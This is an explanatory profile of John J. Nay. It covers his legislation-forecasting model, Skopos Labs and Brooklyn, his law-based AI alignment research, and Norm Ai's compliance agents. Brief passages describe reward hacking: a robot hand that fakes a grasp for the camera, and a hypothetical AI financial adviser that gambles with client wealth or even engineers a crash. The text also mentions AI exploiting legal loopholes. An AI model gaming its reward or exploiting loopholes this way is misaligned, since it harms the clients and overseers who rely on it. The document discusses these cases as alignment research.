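# John J. Nay: from forecasting legislation to law-informed AI and Norm Ai

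## Who is John J. Nay, and how did the early work on predicting Congress lead to two companies?

John J. Nay is an AI researcher who works on the use of computers in law. He is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work. He has also been a fellow at CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, where he studied how law might guide the behaviour of AI systems. His first well-known project was a program that estimated the chance of any bill in the US Congress becoming law. He and two law professors started a company based on it, which later turned to managing investments.

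Nay's early work draws on machine learning and legal informatics. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in example data and uses them to make predictions, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Legal informatics is the study of law as information that computers can store, analyse and reason with. His later work also involves AI alignment and AI agents. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as the people they serve, and society, want. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction at each step.

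Nay earned a master's degree from Vanderbilt University in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2017, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents*. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded his doctoral research. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at New York University (NYU), according to *John Nay*, a profile on Stanford Law School's CodeX site. A later Stanford Law School biography adds an affiliation with Harvard. Both Stanford biographies credit him with creating the first AI course at the NYU School of Law, where he taught as an adjunct professor.

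| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Master's degree, Vanderbilt |
| 2017 | Doctorate, Vanderbilt; law-making paper; PredictGov and Skopos Labs in operation |
| After the doctorate | NYU fellowship, Harvard affiliation, teaching at NYU School of Law |
| 2020 | Skopos Labs forecasts appear in the legal database Westlaw Edge |
| By 2022 | Skopos Labs' investment business operates under the Brooklyn name |
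| By 2024 | CodeX researcher, chief executive of Norm Ai, chairman of Brooklyn |
| 2025 | The asset manager Nuveen announces its purchase of Brooklyn |

Vanderbilt University described Nay's dissertation as being about "dynamic decision-making", and two joint papers from 2016 give an idea of the range. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016), written with the Vanderbilt computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, models how people behave in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose out if both do it. It uses 168,386 individual decisions pooled from many earlier experiments. *Betting and Belief* (2016), which Jonathan Gilligan co-authored, simulates a market in which traders bet on climate outcomes, and examines the conditions under which such betting might bring people's beliefs about climate change closer together.

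### The law-making model

Congress was a harder case of predicting what people will decide, but it had an unusually good public record. Earlier researchers had predicted whether a bill would get out of committee or how a roll-call vote would go, which are both much more common events than enactment. In *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (2017), Nay predicted whether a bill would become law. Of the nearly 70,000 bills that members introduced from 2001 to 2015, only 2,513 became law.

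The model has a text side and a context side. The text side starts from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Nay used word2vec, in which a neural network predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors and adjusts the vectors after each error. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Nay trained one such language model on past bills that had become law and another on past bills that had failed.

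To score a new bill, the program goes through it sentence by sentence and computes how probable each sentence is under either model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of enactment that the sentence points to:

p = πE / (πE + (1 − π)F)

E is the sentence's probability under the model of enacted bills, and F is its probability under the model of failed ones. The starting probability π is the share of the same chamber's bills that became law in all earlier Congresses. Suppose π is 0.04 and a sentence is ten times as probable under the enacted-bill model as under the failed-bill model. Then p is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96), or about 0.29. The ratio of E to F would have to be 24 for p to reach 0.5. The program averages p over all the sentences to score the bill, so a decisive clause counts no more than a routine definition.

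There are thirteen context variables. Several describe the sponsor's home region, terms served, party's share of seats, and seniority and rank on the committees that receive the bill. The others include the number of cosponsors, the chamber, the month, the official subject and the length of the text.

Three models then take in these variables together with two text scores, one for the full text and one for the title. A random forest grows many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. A gradient boosted machine adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The third is a regularised logistic regression, a linear model with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. Nay combined the three by "stacking". Another logistic regression sets a non-negative weight for each model, based on the models' predictions for training bills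 that were held out when they were fitted.

Nay tested the model as it would be used in practice, training it only on past Congresses to forecast the next one. Full texts of all bills exist only from the 103rd Congress (1993–1995) onward, and the model needs several Congresses of training data, so he started by forecasting all bills in the 107th (2001–2003). He then added those bills to the training data and forecast the 108th, repeating the process through the 113th Congress (2013–2015). The seven rounds produced forecasts for 68,863 bills.

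This strict order in time meant that Nay's models could not have been trained on the outcomes they were predicting. A large language model may have been, because its training data includes a large part of the internet. *Large Language Models* (2024), a work on how economists should use such systems, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each of 10,000 randomly chosen bills was likely to pass the House or the Senate. One version of the question included an instruction to use no information from after the bill's introduction.

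### How good were the forecasts?

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a bad measure for an event this rare. Nay gives the example of a model that predicts that no bill will be enacted, which is 96% accurate but wrong about every bill that became law. He therefore relied on measures that use the predicted probabilities, including the AUC and the Brier score.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen enacted bill has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed bill. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with enactment counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the bill becomes law and 0.81 if it fails.

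Nay ran everything twice, with the data available when a bill was introduced and with the newest version of its text and other details.

| Forecast based on | AUC at introduction | Brier at introduction | AUC, newest data | Brier, newest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.021 |
| Full text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
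| Title only | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.81 | 0.049 |
| Baseline | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |

The baseline uses the past enactment rate of a bill's chamber as the bill's chance of becoming law. It beats a coin toss because 4.3% of House bills became law, compared with 2.5% of Senate bills.

The Brier scores are all small because few bills become law. A forecast of zero for every bill would score about 0.036, so the relative improvement matters more. The full model cut the baseline's error by 40% with the newest data and by about 17% at introduction. At introduction, its predictive power came mostly from context, meaning a bill's sponsor and circumstances. Text alone helped to rank new bills, but its Brier score was no better than the baseline's, and adding text to context raised the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.85.

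The 0.96 needs more careful interpretation than the 0.85 because the newest data partly reveal the result. In the test, 87% of the bills never changed after introduction because they got no further. A bill with a later version has usually advanced, and bills gain cosponsors and pages as they advance. Nay saw traces of this in the model. Longer texts lowered the forecast with data from introduction but raised it with the newest data. With the newest data, a text dated to the second year of a Congress also raised the forecast, because it suggested that somebody was still working on the bill.

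The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, is the extreme case. Its bill, H.R. 3590, began as a short measure on housing tax changes for members of the armed forces and was 906 pages long shortly before enactment. The forecast was 0.23 on the first text and 0.6 on the last, but the two texts contained largely different policies. The paper deliberately compares the two conditions to find out how much later information adds. For someone who wants to know early which bills matter, the 0.85 is the more useful figure.

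Press coverage used the larger number. The Living Library's *Artificial intelligence can predict which congressional bills will pass*, an excerpt from a *Science* news story, reported that the program was about 65% better than guessing that a bill would fail. That figure matches the AUC on the newest data divided by the baseline's (0.96 / 0.58). The same division for forecasts at introduction gives 47%. A ratio of AUCs is an odd way to report improvement, since a coin toss already scores 0.5.

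Nay also used the model to study law-making. A bill's predicted chance of enactment was much higher if its sponsor belonged to the majority party or had served longer in Congress. Bills on taxation and foreign trade did badly, in part because Congress often folds tax bills into other bills. In House bills on climate change, the words "impacts" and "effects" were associated with enactment, while "warming" and "global" were associated with failure. Nay warned that these estimates are not causal, so swapping one word for another would not necessarily help a bill.

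Later work has also tried to predict how individual members vote on a given bill. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) describes language models that imitate members, drawing on their Twitter posts, and tests whether the models' output helps with these predictions.

### PredictGov and Skopos Labs

The forecasts were already public when the paper appeared in May 2017. Nay had founded Skopos Labs with two law professors, J.B. Ruhl, who directed Vanderbilt's Program on Law and Innovation, and Oliver Goodenough, who directed the Center for Legal Innovation at Vermont Law School. Their first product was PredictGov, a website with a probability for every pending bill. They offered more detailed analysis by subscription.

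Most people who saw the forecasts saw them on GovTrack, a free site for following Congress that had about 10 million visitors in 2016. GovTrack had published its own estimates of a bill's chances since 2012. It later replaced them with Skopos Labs' scores "for some years", according to GovTrack.us' *About Us*.

In an interview for the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017), Nay said the company started with legislation because it has large effects and because the data were public, unlike in many other areas of law. He conceded that people who work on legislation in Washington doubted the predictions, though they more readily believed that software could sort and compare huge amounts of text. Nay was surprised by how often the same content reappeared from one Congress to the next. He presented the program as a tool to help human experts, who would still work out what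 a bill meant legally. He thought artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, was "really far away".

Nay said in the interview that the factors behind a forecast show what policymakers should or shouldn't do to improve a bill's chances, but this is a causal claim, which the paper expressly disclaims.

The site's best-known forecast concerned the American Health Care Act, the Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act. PredictGov put its chance at 15% after its introduction on 20 March 2017, and the figure had not changed when Republican leaders withdrew the bill before a vote on 24 March. Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?*, from April 2017, credited the site with predicting that the bill would be shelved. But the House revived the bill and passed it in May, and it failed in the Senate in July.

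The bill never became law, but this does very little to show that 15% was the right forecast, because failure was also compatible with a forecast of 5% or 40%. By the Brier score, PredictGov did worse on this bill than a flat guess of 6%, which Vanderbilt gave as the upper limit for the average bill. PredictGov's penalty was 0.0225, compared with 0.0036 for the flat guess. The only way to check a 15% forecast is to collect many of them and see whether about 15% of the bills become law.

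The 2017 paper includes a test on that scale, but its scores may not apply to the website. Vanderbilt said PredictGov used hundreds of variables, including economic trends, and updated every 24 hours. The published model used thirteen context variables and no economic data. Neither of the university's articles gives a score for the live forecasts.

Skopos Labs gained a larger commercial outlet in February 2020, when Thomson Reuters added a tool called Legislative Insights to Westlaw Edge, its research service for lawyers. Above the Law's *Westlaw Uses AI To Prove Legislatures Are Entirely Predictable* (2020) reported on the launch, though its headline greatly overstates what the tool did. The tool gave each bill a "Probability of Enactment" score based on more than 250 factors, including the bill's text, the make-up of Congress and gross domestic product. It also listed the industries that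 the bill would probably affect. Thomson Reuters had also invested in Skopos Labs through its venture fund, according to ABA Journal's *New feature in Westlaw Edge predicts legislative outcomes*.

### From Skopos Labs to Brooklyn

The list of affected industries suggests that the business was moving toward finance. If a bill would hurt one industry and help another, its chance of passing is worth money to an investor. Vanderbilt had mentioned finance as a possible use in 2017. FinTech Sandbox's company profile, *Skopos Labs, Inc*, says public policy has become the "largest source of market inefficiency" and lists asset managers, lawyers and corporations as customers for forecasts of events and their effects on markets.

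The next company in Nay's biography is Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence Research, the parent of an investment adviser called Brooklyn Investment Group. Built In NYC's *Brooklyn Investment Group* lists Nay and Erkko Etula as its co-founders. Etula had been a managing director at Goldman Sachs and, before that, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to Informa Connect's *Erkko Etula*.

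Skopos Labs and Brooklyn were legally one company, although they look like separate ventures with different founders and customers. In a December 2024 press release, Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence Research (2024) identified itself as a "d/b/a of Skopos Labs, Inc.", meaning a name under which Skopos Labs did business. The advisory subsidiary, Brooklyn Investment Group, was formerly named SkopeAI, LLC, according to its *Form CRS* (2023), a summary that advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give to their clients. The exact date of the change is less clear, but the Brooklyn names were in use by June 2022, when Apex Fintech Solutions (2022) announced an agreement with the firm.

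So the same corporation continued, but forecasting Congress seems to have mattered less and less to its business. Two later descriptions of the business don't mention legislation. In 2023 the adviser asked clients which topics interested them and used AI to suggest matching stock portfolios, for an annual fee of 0.5% of the assets. By the end of 2024 the company was selling "direct indexing", in which an investor owns the shares in an index individually instead of through a fund. The investor can then leave some shares out, or sell those that have lost value to reduce a tax bill.

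Nay was Brooklyn's first chief executive. By 2024, when a Stanford Law School biography listed him under CodeX and Norm Ai, he had become Brooklyn's chairman and Etula was running the company. Nuveen, the investment arm of the US pension provider TIAA, had formed a partnership with Brooklyn in 2023 and taken a minority stake. On 17 June 2025 Nuveen (2025) announced that it was buying both the adviser and its parent.

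The companies did not disclose the price, and the size of the business is also uncertain. Investment Management Deals Blog's *Nuveen to Acquire Brooklyn* (2025) reported that Brooklyn managed about $522.71 million in assets in May 2025, while Nay's most recent Stanford biography, written after the sale, puts the figure at "billions of dollars". Growth under Nuveen or a different way of counting could explain the gap.

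## How did Nay come to AI alignment, and what did the research at Stanford propose and test?

By September 2022 Nay was working on AI alignment at CodeX while still involved in Brooklyn. On 25 September he published a short post, *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data* (2022), on Stanford Law School's site. He put much the same text on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people often discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Effective Altruism Forum version was titled *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*. The posts announced a long article that he had already drafted, which a Northwestern University law journal published in April 2023 as *Law Informs Code*. Nay also uses that name for the research agenda, whose main idea is that AI should learn human goals and values from legal texts, concepts and methods.

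Nay again treated law as data, which is the clearest link to his earlier work. He had trained a model on old bills to predict what Congress would do, and now he wanted AI to learn from statutes, contracts and court opinions how people expect one another to behave. He placed the project in the tradition of Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., an American judge who described legal duties as predictions. For Holmes, a duty to keep a contract means only that you will have to pay damages if you break it. This predictive view of law suits machine learning. Nay cites his bill-forecasting paper only in the article's footnotes.

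Any further connection is inference. Investment advisers such as Brooklyn owe their clients a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest, and this became Nay's main example. He may also have changed his mind about the pace of AI. In 2017 he called artificial general intelligence "really far away", but he opened the Stanford post with a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 37 years.

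### The argument for law

The argument starts from a weakness in how developers train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earn more. The reward formula can't list every situation the agent will meet, and training covers only a small sample of them, so the agent learns to maximise a stand-in for what people want. In an example Nay gives, evaluators watched a robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

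Changing an AI's goal to fix one problem may create another. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Nay imagines an AI financial adviser told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. It takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a vast fortune can raise the average. The designers then tell it to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next version gives the client assets with a high market value, but she can't sell them without collapsing their price. A more capable system might even bet against shares that a plane crash would hurt, then cause the crash.

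Contracts and statutes present a similar problem, because the people who write them can't foresee every situation in which they will apply. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already compared AI alignment with incomplete contracts in 2019. They concluded that AI would need to replicate human cognitive processes, whereas Nay wanted to use the legal system's existing tools and records.

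The most important of these tools is the legal standard. A rule such as "Do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is easy to check, but a driver who obeys it may get a dying passenger to hospital too late. A standard such as "Drive reasonably" covers the emergency without mentioning it, but a human driver can't know for sure in advance whether a court will find the driving reasonable. For AI, Nay expected the main difficulty to be learning the standard, which would take a lot of data and testing. A model could then easily apply it to situations that nobody had listed.

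Even simple rules need interpretation. In an experiment that Nay cites, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same driving data. Courts have developed methods for interpreting statutes and reasoning from earlier cases. Nay proposed that AI could learn these methods from legal texts and from feedback from lawyers, of whom the United States has more than 1.3 million.

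Nay thought AI should use law to learn society's values as well as to interpret instructions. The main alternative was to build in an ethical theory. He objected that nobody has the authority to choose one for everybody affected and that there is no agreed way to revise the choice later, whereas democracies have institutions for making and revising such choices. He considered statutes better evidence of citizens' values than polls because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their jobs, while polls cover only prominent issues and depend heavily on wording. He also argued that companies have a reason to prefer AI that understands the law because they want to avoid fines and prison sentences, whereas AI that always does the most moral thing may be at a disadvantage in the market.

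### What one person wants and what society forbids

Nay distinguished two uses of law. Contracts, and the standards that fill their gaps, would help an AI system work out what one person wants. The system would learn what society doesn't want it to do from public law, such as statutes and regulations. Nay warned that progress on the first task alone could make the world less safe, because an AI system that served its owner perfectly might advance the interests of a small, powerful group at everyone else's expense.

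Neither use depends on punishing an AI system. The article does not cover the enforcement of law on AI or on the people behind it, which Nay calls "Law Governs Code." Nay argued that AI can treat law as information about what people expect, and that past enforcement is part of that information. A ruling against a company is useful training data even if no court could meaningfully punish the AI that learns from it.

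He also insisted that only humans should make law, because statutes shaped by AI would no longer be a reliable record of human values.

### Fiduciary duty in one case

Company directors owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, as investment advisers do to clients. A party to an ordinary contract may act selfishly within its terms, but a fiduciary has to put the other person first. Nay compares the duty of care with an AI system's ability to do useful work, and the duty of loyalty with its faithful pursuit of human ends. By law, any gains from a fiduciary relationship belong to the client by default, so a fiduciary who wants a share has to disclose the opportunity and ask.

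To turn this standard into training data, Nay built a system that splits court opinions into steps. Each step has a state (the facts so far), an action and a "legal reward" (the court's view of the action). One opinion concerned M&T Bank's retirement plan for its employees. In the first step, the bank appoints or removes members of the committee that runs the plan, and the reward is "unsure". In the second, the plan offers between 23 and 34 investment options. After buying Wilmington Trust, the bank adds six of that firm's expensive, poorly performing funds to its own offerings, and the reward is "negative".

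An agent trained on many such steps might learn not to fill a client's account with its owner's costly products, even if no rule mentioned those products. But a model could also get the right answer, "negative", from the adjectives alone, because the funds are already described as expensive and poor-performing in the description of the action. Nay acknowledges that language models often learn such false clues. The description may also be one side's account. It refers to a "putative" class of employees, which means the court had not yet approved the group lawsuit, and judges writing opinions at that stage often repeat what the plaintiffs allege.

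### Tests on language models

Nay then tested how well existing models could make legal judgements. For the fiduciary test, he used thousands of labels made from US court opinions. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), he asked models whether a bill in Congress was relevant to a particular company. He gave them the bill's title, summary and subjects, and the business description from the company's annual report.

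| Accuracy, January 2023 | Model from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper | OpenAI's previous release | OpenAI's latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | 27% | 73% | 78% |
| Relevance of a bill to a company | Not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 2020 model did worse than random guessing on fiduciary duty. The rise to 78% supports Nay's claim that models understand legal standards better as their general capabilities improve. It is weaker evidence that a model would behave as a fiduciary, since the test measured only whether the model's answers matched the labels.

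The lobbying result is less impressive than it looks. The test had 485 pairs of bills and companies, and always answering "not relevant" would have been right 70.9% of the time. The best model, text-davinci-003, beat that by only about 20 pairs. Nay called its confidence ratings "relatively well calibrated", but they were much too high. The model rated its confidence above 90 out of 100 on 433 pairs and was right on only 79% of them. It was right on roughly 40% of the rest, so the ratings were still informative.

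Nay also had the model write letters to the sponsors of bills it classified as relevant. On behalf of the drug company Alkermes, it wrote a letter supporting a bill that would require Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, to negotiate drug prices. Nay then added instructions to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. In the new letter, the model still praised the bill but asked that negotiators consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing.

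Nay thought such tools might make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and ordinary citizens. He worried mainly that companies would supervise the tools less and less, and that policy could drift away from what citizens want without any AI system intending it. Such drift would also undermine his alignment proposal, which relies on law as a record of human views.

The third test, reported in *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023), was on tax law. Nay, Karamardian and colleagues chose it partly because they could check thousands of answers automatically. Performance improved with each OpenAI release. The models did best with better prompts and the correct legal texts, but still did worse than expert tax lawyers. Nay was also one of about 40 co-authors of LegalBench (2023), a collection of 162 tasks for testing legal reasoning.

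Researchers have since moved on to harder tests. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme asked advanced models to check strategies for minimising US taxes, fill gaps in incomplete ones and invent new ones. One model came up with an apparently new strategy, a far more creative use of tax law than applying it to prepared examples.

### Objections and replies

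In the forum post *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*, Nay described law as an engine that turns human values into "legible directives". One commenter replied that a directive is legible only to a particular reader, and that the readers of law have always been human. The commenter argued that an AI system that didn't already try to follow the spirit of the law would not find that spirit in the law, but still thought legal text was valuable evidence of what vague standards mean in practice. Nay accepted much of this and restated his goal as teaching AI to follow the spirit of the law in a way that people would recognise, with people writing the directives and AI learning to interpret them.

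Another commenter pointed out that lawyers and judges bring vast common sense to their work. Law also deals mostly with conflicts, so it may omit values that people rarely fight over because they are obvious. Nay agreed that the need for background knowledge was an open question for his proposal and for others. He also conceded that public law mainly prohibits conduct, which makes it a poor guide to the goals AI should pursue. He suggested combining law with other sources of values.

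The same commenter asked whose law AI should learn, since many Americans would object to Chinese law and many Chinese people to American law. Nay liked the commenter's suggestion to look for principles that all legal systems share, and included it in the 2023 article. But he based the argument on US law and the legitimacy of democracy, and one of his recommendations was to spread democracy so that AI would have more democratic law to learn from. This does little to help a developer whose product has to work today in countries with very different governments.

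Nay acknowledges that even in a democracy, law reflects who has held power. His forecasting work gives a reason to take this seriously, because a bill's chances depended so much on its sponsor's party and seniority. So the absence of a law is poor evidence that citizens don't want one. Nay proposed giving less weight to laws that express citizens' views badly, including those shaped by historical injustice, and using ethics where the law is prejudiced or doesn't address a question. But somebody has to decide which laws are prejudiced, and the law can't settle that by itself, so the disagreements about ethics that Nay hoped to avoid would return.

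The hardest objection to the proposal is that an AI system can understand the law without being motivated to follow it. Tax advisers who look for loopholes, for example, understand tax law very well. Nay's article is mainly about specifying goals, and he treats the tendency of some AI systems to seek power or resist correction as a separate problem. He writes that AI that understands the law would be easier to govern, provided its dishonesty and power-seeking stay the same. He also warns that AI could exploit loopholes aggressively, but replies in a footnote that the legal system adopts "quick solutions" to them. The new tax strategy found in 2025 weakens this reply, because AI may discover loopholes faster than legislators can close them.

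### Law-following AI and legal alignment

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI and law, deals with motivation more directly. In a comment on the forum post, he said that he had explored "very similar ideas" in his own series on law-following AI, and that he and Nay seemed to have converged. He later gave Nay feedback on the fiduciary paper. Nay quotes O'Keefe's definition of a law-following AI as a system designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of laws, as if they applied to it as they would to a human. Nay treats law chiefly as a source of information about what people want, while O'Keefe treats it as a set of obligations. In 2025 O'Keefe and co-authors applied the idea to AI agents, arguing that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when users order them to.

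Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and co-authors (2026) use the wider term "legal alignment". It covers compliance with the content of law, which is close to O'Keefe's proposal, and using legal interpretation to guide an AI system's reasoning, which is close to Nay's. It also covers drawing on legal concepts to make AI systems more reliable and trustworthy, much as Nay did with fiduciary duty.

Nay had hoped that democratic law would spare society from companies that "dictate their ethics by fiat". Anthropic, a leading AI developer, trains its general-access Claude models with a constitution it wrote itself. It published the current version in January 2026 as "Claude's new constitution".

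### The 2025 white paper

Nay returned to the argument in a 2025 white paper, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, which reuses much of the original's wording but is far shorter, at 22 pages, and has a narrower aim. The most ambitious goal in 2023 was to embed legal concepts and standards in AI generally, whereas in 2025 it was to embed them in "specialized Legal AI and Regulatory AI systems", which would act as guardrails for other AI agents. Nay had mentioned this possibility in 2023, but only in a footnote.

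Nay also removed the long sections on how legal understanding might grow with AI capabilities and how to train models on legal data. He had claimed that law "uniquely fulfills" the requirements for an alignment framework, but now wrote that it "uniquely has the potential" to address the problem. He kept the warning about loopholes but removed the reassuring footnote.

The original plan required an AI system to learn the law and also act on it. The new design partly avoids the second requirement, because a separate guardrail could stop an agent that had learned the law but was about to break it, as long as the guardrail detected the action in time and assessed it correctly. The narrower aim also fits the compliance business of Norm Ai, which Nay was running by then.

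## What does Norm Ai do, and how does it relate to Nay's views on alignment?

Nay founded Norm Ai in 2023, the year *Law Informs Code* came out. In *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, a July 2026 podcast interview from the American Arbitration Association, he explained that the name refers to setting norms for legal AI and for AI agents governed by law. The company sells software that checks whether documents, and increasingly the actions of other AI systems, comply with regulations. It also supplies the AI for an affiliated law firm, Norm Law.

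Nay (2024) introduced the company on 23 January 2024 with a statement about two problems. The first was the burden of complying with regulation, which he called "sludge". The number of restrictive words in US federal regulations had grown from 400,000 to more than 1,000,000 in 50 years, and Americans were spending more than 10 billion hours a year on paperwork. The second was whose values AI should follow as it takes on more autonomous roles, and his answer was again the law. He proposed to solve both problems by turning regulations into AI agents.

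A business such as a bank will pay to make compliance cheaper, but it has much less reason to pay for AI that reflects society's values until it uses AI agents that could break the law on its behalf. Norm Ai therefore started with compliance, and its first products checked content from asset managers, broker-dealers and insurers.

### How a regulation becomes an agent

Norm Ai uses the term "Regulatory AI agent" for an AI agent that checks whether a document or action complies with a regulation. In Norm Ai's interview *What is a Regulatory AI Agent?* (2025), Nay used the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's marketing rule, which governs how investment advisers advertise. Norm Ai's lawyers break the rule into its requirements and arrange them in a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next.

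Many of these questions involve a legal standard, such as whether a disclosure is clear enough. Ordinary code can't answer those, so the program calls a large language model. The lawyers can attach guidance to each question, including advice from outside law firms, as Nay explained in the lecture that Vanderbilt Law School reported. In 2024 the frameworks had hundreds of components, according to Norm Ai's *legal engineering two years in*.

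Take an invented case. An adviser wants to email 500 people a brochure for its services. The brochure quotes a client who says that her fund "never has a bad year", and the adviser cut her fees in return for the quotation. An agent of this kind might work through the brochure as follows:

1. **Is it an advertisement?** It offers advisory services to more than one person, so the rule applies.
2. **Does it contain a testimonial?** It quotes a client, so the agent follows the branch on testimonials.
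3. **Did the adviser compensate her?** The brochure doesn't mention the lower fees, so somebody has to tell the agent about them.
4. **Are the disclosures clear and prominent?** The adviser must disclose that she is a client, that it compensated her, and any material conflict of interest. All this is in small grey print on the last page. A language model judges that it isn't prominent enough.
5. **Can the adviser support the factual claims?** A language model picks out "never has a bad year" and asks for evidence.

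The agent would then report which requirements the brochure fails and suggest changes. The adviser could move the disclosures next to the quotation and delete the claim about bad years. A compliance officer would review the findings and decide what to do. The disclosure step is useful because, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reported, missing disclosures were the mistake SEC examiners found most often with testimonials.

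The tree makes the result easier to check than a chatbot's single answer, because a reviewer who disagrees can find the question where it went wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Norm Ai raises $27M to help businesses handle regulatory compliance* (2024) reported that users can also trace findings back to the regulation, and that reviews take minutes instead of days. But the fourth step still requires judgement, and the tree can't reveal a fee cut that nobody mentioned. If the lawyers leave out a requirement, the agent won't check for it.

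### Legal engineers

Lawyers called legal engineers build the trees. They build and test AI agents full time instead of practising law, and they use an internal drag-and-drop tool, the Legal Engineering Automation Platform (LEAP), instead of writing code. Usually an expert explains a rule to a programmer, who may misunderstand it, so Nay wanted the expert to build the system directly.

Nay said in the American Arbitration Association interview that most legal engineers join after about five years at a law firm, and almost none have written much code before. Norm Ai's *legal engineering a paradigm shift in law* describes a typical day, which begins with updates from financial regulators, followed by several hours of turning legal standards into structured rules. A second certified legal engineer has to review any change to the regulatory logic, according to FinTech Global's *How legal engineering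 is reshaping regulatory analysis* (2026). Nay (2026) reported in *legal quants on wall st* that the company had 50 attorneys working as legal engineers by April 2026.

The second review matters because people can turn even a simple law into very different programs, as the speed-limit experiment that Nay cited in 2023 showed. But it is only a partial safeguard, because colleagues with the same training may misread a rule in the same way. Nay told the Vanderbilt audience that the initial work on a regulation could eventually serve everyone subject to it. In that case, a mistake in the tree or an overly lenient reading of the rule would also affect all of them.

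### Investors and clients

Norm Ai has raised most of its money from financial firms, many of which have large compliance departments. Norm Ai's *norm emerges from stealth* (2024) describes the seed round, and Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Vanguard Invest Funds in Compliance AI Startup* (2025) describes the March 2025 round.

| Announced | Amount | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $11.1 million | Coatue (lead) and others |
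| June 2024 | $27 million | Coatue (lead), Blackstone, Citi, TIAA and others |
| March 2025 | $48 million | Coatue, Vanguard, Blackstone and others |
| November 2025 | $50 million | Blackstone |
| July 2026 | $120 million | Khosla Ventures (lead), Blackstone and others |

The last round valued the company at $1.2 billion. The five amounts add up to about $256 million, but Norm Ai (2026) put the total at more than $260 million. Smaller investments may explain the gap. For example, Nay (2026) announced an investment by the financier Henry Kravis alongside Blackstone's, but did not give the amount.

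Norm Ai usually describes its customers by their size. In July 2026 it said that clients with more than $30 trillion in assets under management used its technology, and its website has since given figures of $35 trillion and $50 trillion. These totals are a poor guide to the size of Norm Ai's business, because they include all of a large asset manager's assets even if the manager uses the software for a single task.

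Blackstone, the investment firm, has the closest relationship with Norm Ai. It invests in the company, uses its software to review regulated content, and is a client of Norm Law, whose services it helps develop. Blackstone's head of compliance and chief technology officer also sit on Norm Ai's advisory bodies. LawNext reported that Blackstone's chief legal officer, John Finley, described the software's effect as highly positive, but these ties mean he was not an independent judge.

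Blackstone's continued use would be better evidence than praise, because the company spends a lot on legal work. It paid one law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, $101.3 million in 2024, according to LLRX's *When Your Biggest Client Starts Eating Your Firm*. Bills that large give Blackstone good reason to drop a service that works badly, but also a reason to promote a cheaper competitor.

### Norm Law

Norm Law LLP opened in New York in November 2025 as an "AI-native" law firm, organised around AI from the start. Mike Schmidtberger became its chairman in January 2026. He had led Sidley Austin, one of the world's largest law firms, from 2018 to 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm* (2026). LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026) reported that the firm opened a second office, in Washington, in August 2026.

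The legal notice in Norm Ai's *We build the interface between law and AI* says that Norm Law is an independent firm that buys technology and services from Norm Ai, and that Norm Ai itself gives no legal advice. Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm*, calls Norm Law Norm Ai's "captive firm". Both can be true, because a firm can be legally separate and still depend on one supplier. New York doesn't allow non-lawyers to own law firms, which probably explains the arrangement. LawNext asked how the bodies that regulate lawyers would view it.

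Schmidtberger described a typical assignment to Wooff. The client's legal department sends an email, which goes straight to an AI agent. The agent does the work first, and a senior associate reviews and improves it before sending it to the client or to the other side in a negotiation. A partner has ultimate responsibility for the deal.

In Nay's example, deal documents arrive at midnight, and the agent can compare them with the agreed terms, standard forms and the client's known preferences before any lawyer opens them. The agent has a general layer for the type of deal and a second layer for the client, which grows with each assignment. A firm loses much of what a human associate knows about a client when that associate leaves, and Nay presents the agent as a "digital associate" that stays with the firm.

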